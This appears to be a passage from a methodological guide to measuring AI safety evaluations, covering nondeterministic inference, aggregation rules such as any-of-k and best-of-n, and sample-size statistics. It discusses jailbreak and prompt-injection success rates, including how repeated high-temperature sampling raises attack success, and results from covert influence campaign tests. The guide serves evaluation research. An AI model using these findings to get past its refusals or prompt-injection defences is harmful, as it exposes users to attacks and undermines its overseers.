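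Each token's score depends on a great many additions. The graphics processor (GPU) that runs the model splits long sums into pieces, adds the pieces in parallel and combines the results. How it splits them can depend on the batch size, which is the number of requests it processes together. On a shared server, the batch size depends on how many other people are using the model at that moment. The type and number of GPUs also affect the split.

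These differences usually have no visible effect, because one token is well ahead of the rest. They matter when two tokens are almost tied. Suppose the logit for "refuse" is 0.02 above the logit for "comply" in one run, and rounding puts it 0.03 below in the next. Greedy decoding switches from certain refusal to certain compliance, while sampling at temperature 1 lowers the probability of refusal only from 50.5% to 49.3%.

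After one token changes, the model computes all later scores from a different text, and the two outputs can become very different. Longer outputs are more likely to diverge. If rounding changed the chosen token once in every 1,000 steps on average, about 10% of 100-token answers would diverge, compared with 63% of 1,000-token answers and almost all 10,000-token reasoning traces.

Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab (2025) measured the effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. They asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, about Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". A grader would probably give both answers the same verdict, so the number of distinct texts overstates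 the problem for a safety test, which depends on verdicts.

Verdicts can change too, as some refusal labels did in Larsen's greedy runs. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) found larger effects in reasoning models. They ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with greedy decoding in bfloat16 and changed only the GPU type, GPU count and batch size. Accuracy varied by up to 9%, and response length by up to 9,000 tokens.

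In 2026, Dai and Fan tested models on commercial services by asking them to count the letters in strings of identical letters. A model's counting capacity is the length up to which it usually gives the exact number. They scanned ten models five more times each around that length. For the nine models without temperature control, the standard deviation of the five estimates was between 0.7% and 6.0% of the capacity. The tenth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, ran at temperature 0 and had the widest spread, at 7.2%, with estimates of 370, 424, 407, 370 and 370.

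This doesn't mean that temperature 0 made the model less stable, because Dai and Fan divided each spread by the capacity from their original scan, which was unusually low for Sonnet 4.6, at 320. Dividing by the average of the five new estimates instead gives 5.9%, close to the 5.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The replies themselves are better evidence. On the string lengths that all five scans covered, the five verdicts (exact or not) agreed 83% of the time. Independent random draws with the same accuracy would have agreed 87% of the time, and a deterministic model 100%. The experiment can't separate rounding from other differences between servers, and it includes only one model at temperature 0.

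The estimates were fairly stable because each pooled many replies, much as a mean rate pools many prompts. But the rescans began near the expected limit, so they could not detect a much earlier failure. When Dai and Fan started from shorter strings, the spread reached 12% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and they concluded that a single scan can differ from others of the same model by 20% to 30%.

He's team removed the variation in their own setup with batch-invariant computation, which adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. They rewrote three operations (normalization, matrix multiplication and attention), and all 1,000 Feynman answers came out identical. This made generation slower. On one GPU running the smaller Qwen3-8B, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after an improvement to the attention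 step.

Batch invariance makes a run repeatable on one combination of hardware and software, but a second laboratory with different GPUs may still get different text. Yuan's team proposed doing the arithmetic in 32-bit precision, which also helps across machines. Rounding errors become much smaller, so they less often change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, but the model uses more memory and runs more slowly. People who run the model themselves can use both remedies, while users of a hosted model depend on the provider.

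Exact repeatability helps in finding a bug but is less useful for estimating a rate. By the timings above, the extra computing time needed to make 1,000 answers repeatable could instead produce about 600 more samples, which would reduce the uncertainty in the estimate.

### Checking a route before an experiment

The provider's documentation is the place to start, but it covers only the provider's own interface. A short test can show how the whole route, including any intermediary, handles the settings.

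To check whether the temperature setting was applied, the team can send a prompt with many acceptable short answers, such as a request to name any city, ten times at temperature 0 and ten times at temperature 1. If, for example, the favorite answer has a probability of 30% at temperature 1 and the runner-up 15%, their logits differ by 0.69, which is large compared with a rounding error. A route that applies temperature 0 should therefore return the favorite nearly every time. If the route ignores the setting, both sets of answers will vary about equally, and the chance of getting the favorite ten times in a row is about 6 in a million. The test is less reliable for reasoning models, because their answers also depend on the reasoning that came before.

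One or two differing answers at temperature 0 don't prove that the setting was ignored. Dai and Fan sent the same counting prompt eight times at temperature 0 through a company that resells access to models, got two different answers, and concluded that the route had no temperature control. Rounding could also have produced two answers if the model gave them nearly equal probability. The comparison with temperature 1 helps distinguish these explanations.

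To check whether the effort setting was applied, the team can send the same prompts at the lowest and highest levels and compare the number of reasoning tokens. Similar counts on difficult prompts suggest that the setting isn't reaching the model. This test would probably have exposed OpenRouter's ignored field. A model used as a grader needs the same checks, since it can also run at default settings without anyone noticing.

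A successful status code is weak evidence that a request worked as intended. Dai and Fan found that, for two models, the host's internal error (HTTP 500) arrived with a success code (HTTP 200) and the error message inside the response. Software that checked only the status code would have recorded an empty answer from the model.

The model itself can differ from the one requested. Dai and Fan tested 13 of the reseller's model names with 210 counting prompts each and compared the pattern of wrong answers with their earlier records. The eight Claude names agreed with one another on 197 to 205 of the prompts. The three GPT names and two Grok names all matched one small OpenAI model. The reseller then confirmed that it used a single Opus-class model for all the Claude names and the small OpenAI model for the others.

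Providers also substitute models openly. Anthropic offers an optional fallback that sends refused requests to another model. On October 8, 2026, Google began routing requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Dai and Fan repeatedly scanned Gemini 3.7 Flash, among other models, so anyone who reruns their code with the old model name will now measure Gemini 3.8 Flash.

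## Choosing how to combine samples into one number

After grading its samples, a team has to combine the verdicts into one figure. In the earlier example of 100 harmful requests, the same verdicts gave figures from 4% to 30%, depending on the aggregation rule. The choice of rule can also change which of two models looks safer, and has led researchers to compare attack methods that were allowed very different numbers of tries.

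### Five rules and what they measure

| Rule | What it reports | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rate | Average of the per-prompt rates | How often does a typical user's request get a harmful answer? |
| Any-of-k | Share of prompts with at least one harmful answer in k samples | How many requests can a persistent adversary get answered in k tries? |
| All-of-k | Share of prompts with only harmful answers in k samples | On how many requests does the model fail dependably? |
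| Majority vote | Share of prompts with harmful answers in more than half of k samples | What does the model usually do with each request? |
| Best-of-n | Share of prompts for which the one sample a scorer picks is harmful | What does someone get who draws n answers and uses the one that looks best? |

The mean rate is the only one of the five that doesn't systematically rise or fall with more samples; it just becomes more precise. The any-of-k rate can only rise as k grows and the all-of-k rate can only fall, so a reader needs to know k to interpret either.

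Even when a paper states k, readers can misinterpret it, because papers use the letter for opposite rules. *The Great Pretender* (2026), a study of randomness in jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), defines attack success as a function of k, where a larger k sets a stricter threshold for counting a prompt as a success. Raising k from 1 to 10 can therefore sharply lower that success rate, whereas an any-of-k rate would rise.

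A team that wants dependable good behavior should apply the all-of-k rule to refusals. A model that refuses a request 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of refusing it 100 times in a row. If every output is either a refusal or a harmful answer, this is equivalent to a 63% chance of at least one harmful answer in 100 tries.

Majority voting removes much of the noise in single samples, so Larsen used it as a reference for judging them. It also removes evidence of behavior that appears in only a minority of samples. If a model complies with each harmful request 40% of the time, a majority vote over 5 samples gives a compliance rate of 32%, and a vote over 101 samples gives about 2%, although the model is equally dangerous in both cases. Majority voting suits a product that takes a vote before it answers, but it summarizes risk poorly when users see single answers.

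The result of best-of-n depends on the scorer. Suppose the per-prompt rate is 20% and someone draws five samples. An adversary with a perfect scorer finds a harmful answer whenever there is at least one, which happens 67% of the time, so best-of-5 equals any-of-5. If a developer instead uses a perfect scorer to pick the safest answer, the user sees a harmful one only when all five are harmful, which happens 0.03% of the time. Real scorers make mistakes, so their results fall between these two extremes. A paper that reports a best-of-n figure therefore has to describe the scorer as well as n.

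### Calculating the rates

If a prompt has a per-prompt rate of p and the samples are independent, the probability of at least one harmful answer in k samples is

1 − (1 − p)^k

and the probability that all k are harmful is

p^k

*One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz, 2026) studies repeated attempts at coding, mathematics and reasoning problems, and uses a slightly more general version of the first formula. This version multiplies the failure probabilities of the separate attempts, so it also works when each attempt has a different temperature.

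These formulas apply to one prompt at a time, so the any-of-k rate for a benchmark is the average of the probabilities calculated for each prompt. Putting the mean failure rate into the formula instead overestimates the any-of-k rate whenever failure rates differ between prompts, because it spreads the failures evenly across them.

Calculating the chance of at least one success in several runs from the average single-run rate can give a very large error. *V3AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, ran each combination of task, model and harness (the software through which the model acts) four times under attack. The attack succeeded in 46.0% of single runs. If every combination had the same 46% chance on each run, 91.5% of combinations would have at least one success in four runs. The actual rate was 51.0% for two runs, 53.4% for three and 55.0% for four.

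These four figures imply that the attack succeeded all four times in roughly 37% of the combinations and never in 45%, so only about 18% had mixed results. Most of the variation was between combinations. But *V3AST-Bench* warns that four identical results don't prove that a combination always behaves the same way.

In practice a team doesn't know p. It has n samples for a prompt, of which c show the behavior. It can estimate the any-of-k rate as 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), the formula that Reisizadeh's team used for leaked information. This estimator is better than putting the observed rate c/n into 1 − (1 − p)^k, which for one harmful answer in 10 samples gives an any-of-5 rate of 1 − 0.9^5, or 0.41.

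Chen and colleagues' *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced this estimator for programming problems, with 200 samples per problem and k up to 100. With n = 10 samples, c = 1 of them harmful, and k = 5, there are 252 ways to choose five samples, and 126 of them leave out the harmful one. The estimate is therefore 1 − 126/252, or 0.50. Multiplying the chances that each successive draw misses the harmful sample gives the same fraction as 126/252: 9/10 × 8/9 × 7/8 × 6/7 × 5/6 = 0.50. Software can use this second method to avoid the very large numbers in the first when n is large.

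When a team sees one harmful answer in 10 samples, 0.50 is the better estimate, even though a true rate of 10% gives 0.41. The team doesn't know that the true rate is 10%, and an estimator has to be right on average over all the results the team might have seen. If the true rate is 10%, about 35% of experiments with 10 samples find no harmful answer, and both methods then estimate zero. The unbiased estimator offsets these zeros with higher estimates in other experiments, so it averages 0.41, the correct figure, while the simple method averages only 0.35.

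The all-of-k rate also has an unbiased estimator, C(c, k) / C(n, k), where c of the n sampled answers are harmful. The simple method, (c/n)^k, overestimates this rate on average, whereas it underestimates the any-of-k rate. With 9 harmful answers in 10 and k = 5, the unbiased estimate of the all-of-k rate is 0.50 and the simple one is 0.59.

Neither estimator works when k is larger than n, the number of samples drawn. A prompt with no harmful answers in 10 samples could have a true rate of zero, but it could also have a rate of 3%, which would almost certainly produce at least one harmful answer in 1,000 attempts. Predicting the any-of-1,000 rate from 10 samples therefore requires an assumption about how the rate varies across prompts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) shows how to check such a prediction. The study drew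 10,000 samples per harmful request to establish the any-of-N rates for N up to 1,000, then tried to predict those rates from small random subsets of the same samples.

### How two models can swap places

Two hypothetical models receive the same large set of harmful requests. Model A misbehaves 5% of the time on every request. Model B misbehaves 60% of the time on a tenth of the requests and never on the rest.

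| Rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rate | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| Any-of-2 | 9.8% | 8.4% |
| Any-of-5 | 22.6% | 9.9% |
| Any-of-20 | 64.2% | 10.0% |
| Majority of 5 | 0.1% | 6.8% |
| All-of-5 | below 0.001% | 0.8% |

Model A looks slightly safer by the mean rate, but it is already worse than Model B at two attempts and much worse at 20. Model B's any-of-k rate can't exceed 10%, because 90% of its requests never produce a failure. A team that put B's mean rate into the any-of-k formula would wrongly predict 71% for 20 attempts.

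A company that expects each user to ask once would see fewer harmful answers from A. If users can retry easily and one success is enough, B is far safer. B may also be easier to repair, because its failures share a small set of requests that developers can find and study. The unlearning methods LoUK and BLUR-NPO, discussed earlier, similarly swapped rank between one sample and 128.

### The comparison of 89% with 31%

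In *Catastrophic jailbreak of open-source LLMs via exploiting generation* (2023), Huang, Gupta and colleagues compared their attack method with an established one, GCG, on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat. They reported success rates of 89% for their method and 31% for GCG, and concluded that theirs was more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues showed that the two figures came from different aggregation rules.

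Huang's team tested their own method with 49 decoding configurations and eight samples per configuration, which gave 392 responses per request. A scorer model picked the highest-scoring response, and a separate judge model classified it as a success or failure. The 89% is therefore a best-of-392 rate. The team tested GCG with one decoding configuration and one response per request, so the 31% is a one-sample rate.

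This difference alone could produce a gap of that size. If a request succeeds 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent attempts is 98%. GCG also produced 500 versions of the prompt for each request, so Chouldechova's team suggested counting a request as a success if any of 392 of them worked, which would be more comparable. They did not calculate that figure, so their analysis doesn't show which method would have won with equal attempts.

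They tested how much of the 89% came from the decoding settings and how much from the number of attempts. For the replication mentioned earlier, they kept the original requests but drew 49 samples per request in each configuration, so they could calculate both a one-sample rate and an any-of-49 rate for each. They also added temperatures of 1.5 and 2, since the original experiment had stopped at 1.

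The one-sample rate for the 13B chat model stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. The any-of-49 rate rose with temperature and as top-k and top-p let in more tokens. These results partly contradict the claim by Huang's team that some decoding strategies make the model more vulnerable, at least for someone who asks only once. The 7B chat model's one-sample rate rose more with temperature, so the settings seem to have had some effect of their own on that model.

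The any-of-49 rate can rise while the average stays flat because some requests' success rates move from practically zero to slightly above it. For example, out of 100 requests, 20 might always succeed at a low temperature and 80 might never succeed. Both the one-sample rate and the any-of-49 rate are 20%. At a higher temperature, the 20 might succeed 84% of the time and the 80 might succeed 4% of the time. The one-sample rate is still 20%, but the any-of-49 rate is now about 89%, because a request that succeeds 4% of the time will usually succeed at least once in 49 attempts.

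To check what the scorer contributed, Chouldechova and colleagues also let the judge pick the response as well as grade it, which turns best-of-n into any-of-n. The success rate rose only modestly, so most of the increase over a single sample came from having many attempts, and the scorer's mistakes lowered the rate only a little.

Chouldechova's team then applied the same reasoning to a comparison of 17 jailbreak methods on eight models by Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024). That study gave each method about 50 attempts per request but gave its baseline, the unmodified requests, only one. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the baseline succeeded 31% of the time, the best method 88%, and most other methods less than 60%. When Chouldechova's team sent the unmodified requests to the same model 50 times each at temperature 2, the any-of-50 rate was 83%, higher than most of the jailbreak methods and close to the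 best.

This comparison is only suggestive, because the two teams used different judge models. Many of the 160 requests were also quite mild, such as a question about the subscription model of adult websites, so a high success rate on them doesn't necessarily indicate much danger.

Judge errors also inflate all any-of-k figures. If a judge model wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs, and its errors are independent, a safe model scores 1% on the mean rate but 39.5% on any-of-50 and 98% on any-of-392. Strange text at high temperatures makes such errors more likely. Huang's team found that their judge flagged responses containing only special tokens, and they filtered those out. A team that reports a high any-of-k rate should therefore have people read the successful outputs, especially for prompts with only one success.

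### Attempt counts in system cards

Some system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's safety tests, now report attack success by number of attempts. They do this mainly for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives an early example. On a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, the success rate with 100 attempts would be 99%, so some targets must have been much harder to break than others.

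VentureBeat reported that when Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning, the success rate rose from 17.8% at one attempt to 78.6% by the 200th. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without safeguards.

Not all developers report results this way. When VentureBeat compared developers' documents later in 2026, Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 showed results for several attempt counts, while OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score. The comparison found no multi-attempt results from Google or Meta.

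In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported the probability that an attacker succeeds within 1, 10 or 15 attempts on a newer Gray Swan benchmark. The table also shows what the success rate within 15 attempts would be if every attempt had the same independent chance of success.

| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | 15 attempts, with equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
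| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

GPT-5.6 Sol is about 15 times as vulnerable as Opus 5 to a single attempt and 10 times as vulnerable to 15 attempts. Both ratios are correct, but they measure different risks. Anthropic also compares one attempt against Sol (3.1%) with 15 attempts against Opus 5 (2.0%). This comparison fairly supports the claim that Opus 5 is less vulnerable, because its attacker succeeded less often despite having more tries. However, Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and the other models through public services that may include some.

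The same card contains tests that report both the share of successful attempts and the number of scenarios that attackers broke at least once. These results are for models without additional safeguards:

| Model and test | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, computer use, with reasoning | 200 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 |
| Opus 4.8, computer use, without reasoning | 200 | 6.21% | 9 of 14 |
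| Opus 5, computer use, with reasoning | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 |
| Opus 5, coding, with reasoning | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| Opus 5, browser use, with reasoning | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 |

The first two rows show the same reversal as models A and B, but in real results. Opus 4.8 looks safer without reasoning when measured by successful attempts, but safer with reasoning when measured by scenarios broken. With 14 scenarios, a difference of two could easily be chance, so the result doesn't settle which mode is better.

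The mean doesn't show how successes are distributed across scenarios. In the rows for Opus 5, the success rates in computer use and coding are nearly identical, but all of the roughly 15 successes in computer use came from one scenario, while the 45 or so in coding came from 13. A developer could fix the computer use problem by working on a single weakness.

The browser results need more careful interpretation because that test allowed only 10 attempts per scenario, while the coding test allowed 20 times as many. Opus 5 looks more vulnerable in the browser than in coding when measured by the share of attempts that succeeded (3.70% versus 0.56%), but less vulnerable when measured by the share of scenarios broken (9% versus 33%). The coding attacker had more chances to break each scenario, and the two attackers also differed, so neither comparison shows which setting is riskier.

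Readers need both measures to interpret a general claim of improvement, such as the statement in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. The mean could improve because attackers succeed less often in a few scenarios that they can still break.

Researchers face similar choices when a test gives a score instead of a yes-or-no verdict. Anthropic tested how well models can run a covert influence campaign by running each scenario eight times at the highest difficulty and reporting the median score. The tested models had reduced safety training, and the Opus 5 version scored 23.5 out of 32 on voter suppression and 26 on polarization. The median describes a typical run, but a malicious operator who could repeat the campaign and keep the best result would care more about the highest score.

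### When a worst-case figure is fair

The case for reporting any-of-k rates is that an attacker often needs only one success. If an agent leaks a password in one of 200 attempts, the attacker has the password, and software can automate the attempts at little cost. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of weaknesses in safety evaluation, notes that the usual single-attempt rate can understate this risk.

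But a high k can also exaggerate the danger. Anthropic calls its tests deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually don't know the exact system they are targeting and risk being caught each time they try. If a provider suspends accounts after a few suspicious requests, the any-of-5 rate may be more realistic than the any-of-200 rate.

The any-of-k rate also assumes that the attacker can recognize a success. This is reasonable for a stolen password, which the attacker can try out, but less so for technical instructions that the attacker lacks the expertise to check. One correct answer among 392 is of limited use to someone who can't identify it. In such cases, the better measure is a best-of-n rate with a scorer that the attacker could plausibly have. The scorer in Huang's experiment worked almost as well as the judge, but the team had trained both in the same way on similar data,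 so this is little evidence about what a real attacker could do.

When attack methods are compared, each should have the same k, and k should count calls to the target model, since one "attempt" by a complex method may involve many calls. *Fair ASR* (2026) does this by plotting success against a shared budget of calls. The methods improved and leveled off at different rates, which a single final success rate can hide. The main patterns held when the study recalculated its curves on 2,000 random resamples of the harmful requests, but this check doesn't cover variation from rerunning the attacks, sampling the target model or using a different judge.

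The comparison also needs a baseline that sends the original request k times, as Chouldechova and colleagues recommend. Without it, readers can't tell whether a method contributed anything beyond extra attempts. If resampling alone reaches 83% and a new method reaches 88% with the same number of calls and the same judge, the method has added 5 points. Compared with a one-sample baseline of 31%, it would appear to have added 57.

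The baseline's temperature also matters, because Orly and colleagues found that the best single temperature depends on the number of attempts, k. The best mix of temperatures beat any fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some values of k, but much of this advantage disappeared when they chose the single temperature to suit k. Their tasks measured ability rather than safety, but the same logic applies to a resampling baseline. If its temperature suits one attempt and the team gives it 50, the baseline may be too weak, which would make the new method look better than it is.

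Teams should also choose k before they see the results, because a rate that grows with k gives them an incentive to stop at a convenient point. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends reporting results at several attempt counts and describing how the attempts differ. Near-identical attempts, independent variations and attacks that adapt to earlier answers produce different curves, and the formula for independent samples doesn't describe all of them.

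Many attack programs move on to the next request after the first success. This doesn't change the any-of-k rate, but it can distort the mean success rate. Suppose half of the requests always succeed, half never do, and the program allows 10 attempts per request. It will make one attempt on each easy request and 10 on each hard one, so only about 9% of its attempts will succeed, although the mean rate across requests is 50%. A team that wants both figures should draw all k samples for every request.

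## Choosing the number of samples

Once a team has chosen an aggregation rule, it has to decide how many prompts to test and how many samples to draw from each prompt. Increasing each number reduces a different error, so the precision of a mean rate estimated from 1,000 runs depends on how the team divides them between prompts and samples per prompt.

### Two sources of error

A measured rate would change if the team repeated the experiment, because it might pick other prompts and because the model might give other outputs to the same prompts. If the team tests m prompts and draws k samples for each, the variance of the estimated mean rate is

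Var = (variance of p between prompts)/m + (mean of p(1 − p))/(mk)

where p is the per-prompt rate. The square root of this variance is the standard error, roughly the size of a typical miss. The estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives the usual 95% confidence interval.

Suppose a model never complies with half of all harmful requests of some kind and complies 40% of the time with the other half. The mean rate is 20%. Every per-prompt rate is 0.2 away from that mean, so the variance between prompts is 0.04. The value of p(1 − p) is 0 for one half and 0.24 for the other, so its mean is 0.12. With 100 prompts, the standard errors in percentage points are:

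| Samples per prompt | Total runs | Claim about all requests of this kind | Claim about these 100 prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 300 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| No limit | No limit | 2.0 | 0 |

More samples shrink only the second term of the formula, so the standard error in the third column never falls below 2.0 points.

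A common mistake is to treat the 1,000 runs in the third row as independent. The textbook formula for a proportion then gives a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8/1,000), or 1.3 points, and a confidence interval of 17.5% to 22.5% instead of 15.5% to 24.5%. That standard error would be correct for 1,000 different prompts with one sample each. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a statistical guide from Anthropic, recommends averaging the verdicts for each prompt and then computing the standard error from the spread of those averages, which gives the right answer for any k.

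Miller also shows that extra samples per prompt have rapidly diminishing returns. If per-prompt rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a second sample per prompt cuts the variance by a third and four samples cut it by half, but no number of samples cuts it by more than two-thirds. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found the same pattern on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using the same budget for more questions and, once those ran out, for new wordings of the prompt.

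One sample per prompt is often a good design for estimating a mean rate. Larsen found that a single sample can misjudge an individual prompt, but these errors largely average out over many prompts.

### Claims about a fixed set of prompts

If the claim concerns only the 100 prompts in the test, the first term of the formula disappears, because nobody is generalizing to other prompts. Ten samples per prompt then give a standard error of 1.1 points, so the mistaken figure of 1.3 is slightly too large. A developer who reruns the same test set on each new version of a model can reasonably limit the claim to those prompts.

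The 2026 NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* calls the two targets benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Its analysis of 22 models on three benchmarks found that some pairs differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A paper that reports a difference in accuracy between models therefore has to specify which kind of accuracy it means.

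Most safety claims are about harmful requests in general, so they need the larger standard error. Even that error doesn't account for differences between the test prompts and the requests a deployed model receives. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Those queries were mostly ordinary use, so the benchmarks could still be close to what real attackers send.

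### Lowering the temperature to reduce noise

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, unless the team wants to study the model at the lower temperature, because the change alters the quantity that the test estimates. Greedy decoding removes nearly all the variation between samples, but it can also change the result. If the replies in the earlier example were single tokens drawn at temperature 1, switching to greedy decoding would move the measured compliance rate from 20% to 0% with no visible error, because no request has a compliance rate above 40%.

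Lowering the temperature can also fail to reduce the error even when the mean stays the same. In one of Miller's examples, the rates on a true-or-false test are spread evenly between 0 and 1 at temperature 1. Greedy decoding rounds each rate to 0 or 1, which leaves the mean at 50% but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. With 100 questions, the standard error under greedy decoding is 5.0 points, however often the team repeats the test. At temperature 1, it is also 5.0 points with one sample per question, but falls to 3.2 with ten samples per question. In Miller's other example, the rates range from 1/3 to 1, and greedy decoding also moves the mean, from 67% to 75%.

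When the answer is a single token and the provider reveals token probabilities, Miller recommends using the probability itself as the score. This removes the sampling error without changing the temperature. It doesn't work for free-text answers or for models that reason before answering.

### Errors that more runs do not remove

The variance formula assumes that the team drew its prompts independently. But many test sets contain groups of related prompts, such as one harmful request in ten wordings, and a model that refuses one wording often refuses the others. Clustered standard errors correct for this by adding the products of the deviations from the mean for every pair of prompts in the same group. If related prompts tend to succeed or fail together, these products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. In Miller's calculations with Anthropic models, the correction tripled the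 standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, but raised it by only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test with smaller groups.

Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives a quick approximation of the effective sample size. The design effect is 1 + (g − 1)ρ, where g is the group size and ρ is the correlation within groups. Kaur calculates that groups of 25 prompts with a correlation of only 0.1 reduce a test set's effective size to about 29% of its nominal size.

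Repeated samples of one prompt also form a group. In the example with 100 prompts and ten samples each, the correlation between samples of the same prompt is 0.04/0.16, or 0.25, so the design effect is 3.25. The 1,000 runs therefore give about as much precision as 308 independent runs, and the standard error is 2.3 points, as before. If the 100 prompts also came from ten templates, and the averages of prompts from the same template had a correlation of 0.1, the standard error would rise to 3.1 points.

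Kaur uses Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 to show why papers should name the unit they count. The card reported harmful behavior on 4 of 328 prompts, which gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts. But Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, and the card did not give the number of harmful responses. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, the share of harmful responses could be from 0.2% to 1.2%.

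The choice of grader model also adds error. On 141 responses from a safety benchmark, Messing attributed 43.8% of the variance to the choice among three grader models, and another 16.7% to graders disagreeing about particular responses. Repeating the same grading call contributed less than 0.5% of the variance of the mean. Messing repeated the grading but not the responses, so the 0.5% figure doesn't include the sampling noise of the models under test. Still, a team with one grader can't remove the largest error, which comes from the choice of grader, by drawing more samples.

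*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam et al., 2026) found a similar limit for AI agents. Most of its data came from nine benchmarks, each run with only two or three harnesses. The paper estimated that even an infinite number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some models work better with one harness than another, and only testing with more harnesses averages out that advantage.

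### Small test sets

The usual confidence interval relies on a normal approximation that works poorly for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%. If 1 of 50 prompts produces a harmful answer, the interval runs from −1.9% to 5.9%, although a negative rate is impossible. If none does, the interval shrinks to a single point at 0%, as if the true rate were known exactly.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested such intervals on simulated data with known true rates. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it even less often. The paper recommends the Wilson interval, which for 1 in 50 runs from 0.4% to 10.5%, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all rates as equally likely. Both take one line of code, but they assume independent results, so a team should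 not apply them to 1,000 runs on 100 prompts. For grouped data, only a Bayesian model that included the groups gave accurate intervals in the simulations.

A statistical model can also get more information from a few samples per prompt. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) used five attempts per problem to estimate how an AI model would perform over 60. They estimated the distribution of success rates across problems, then used it to calculate the results for 60 attempts. On three collections of mathematics and science problems, this reduced the average error from about 13–15 points to 1.4–6.6 points. The direct estimators from the previous section were better once the number of attempts reached the target. On a test with only 30 problems, the confidence intervals were 25 to 30 points wide, because a statistical model cannot make up for having too few problems.

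### Behavior too rare to appear in the test

If none of 100 independent runs shows a behavior, its true rate could still be about 3%, since a rate of 3% produces 100 clean runs about 5% of the time. The 95% upper limit on the true rate after n clean runs is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. Kaur calculates an upper limit of 0.57% for a clean result on AdvBench's 520 prompts, if the prompts are independent.

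The scope of the limit depends on how the team divided its runs among prompts. If all 100 samples come from one prompt, the limit applies only to that prompt's failure rate. Sampling 100 prompts once each gives a limit on the mean rate over similar prompts. With ten samples for each of ten prompts, the limit on the mean could be as high as 26%, because the 100 runs contain only ten independent observations if every prompt either always fails or never does.

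To estimate how much a clean result should change someone's mind, Kaur also compares two hypotheses, that the model has some worrying failure rate and that it has half that rate. A clean result favors the lower rate by a factor that depends on the number of runs.

| Worrying rate | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing a failure | Clean runs needed to favor half that rate by a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|
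| 1% | 299 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 460,514 |

Observing no failures on 520 prompts favors a failure rate of 0.5% over 1% by a factor of about 14, which is substantial evidence, but favors 0.05% over 0.1% by a factor of only 1.3. Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks can support claims about common failures but are far too small for rare, catastrophic ones. Comparing two models takes more data than putting an upper bound on one model's failure rate. Kaur estimates that a team would need about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5%.

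These factors depend on comparing each rate with half that rate. If the alternative were a model that never fails, the factor for a 1% rate would be 186 instead of 14, but the factor for a 0.1% rate would still be only 1.7, so the conclusion about rare behavior holds.

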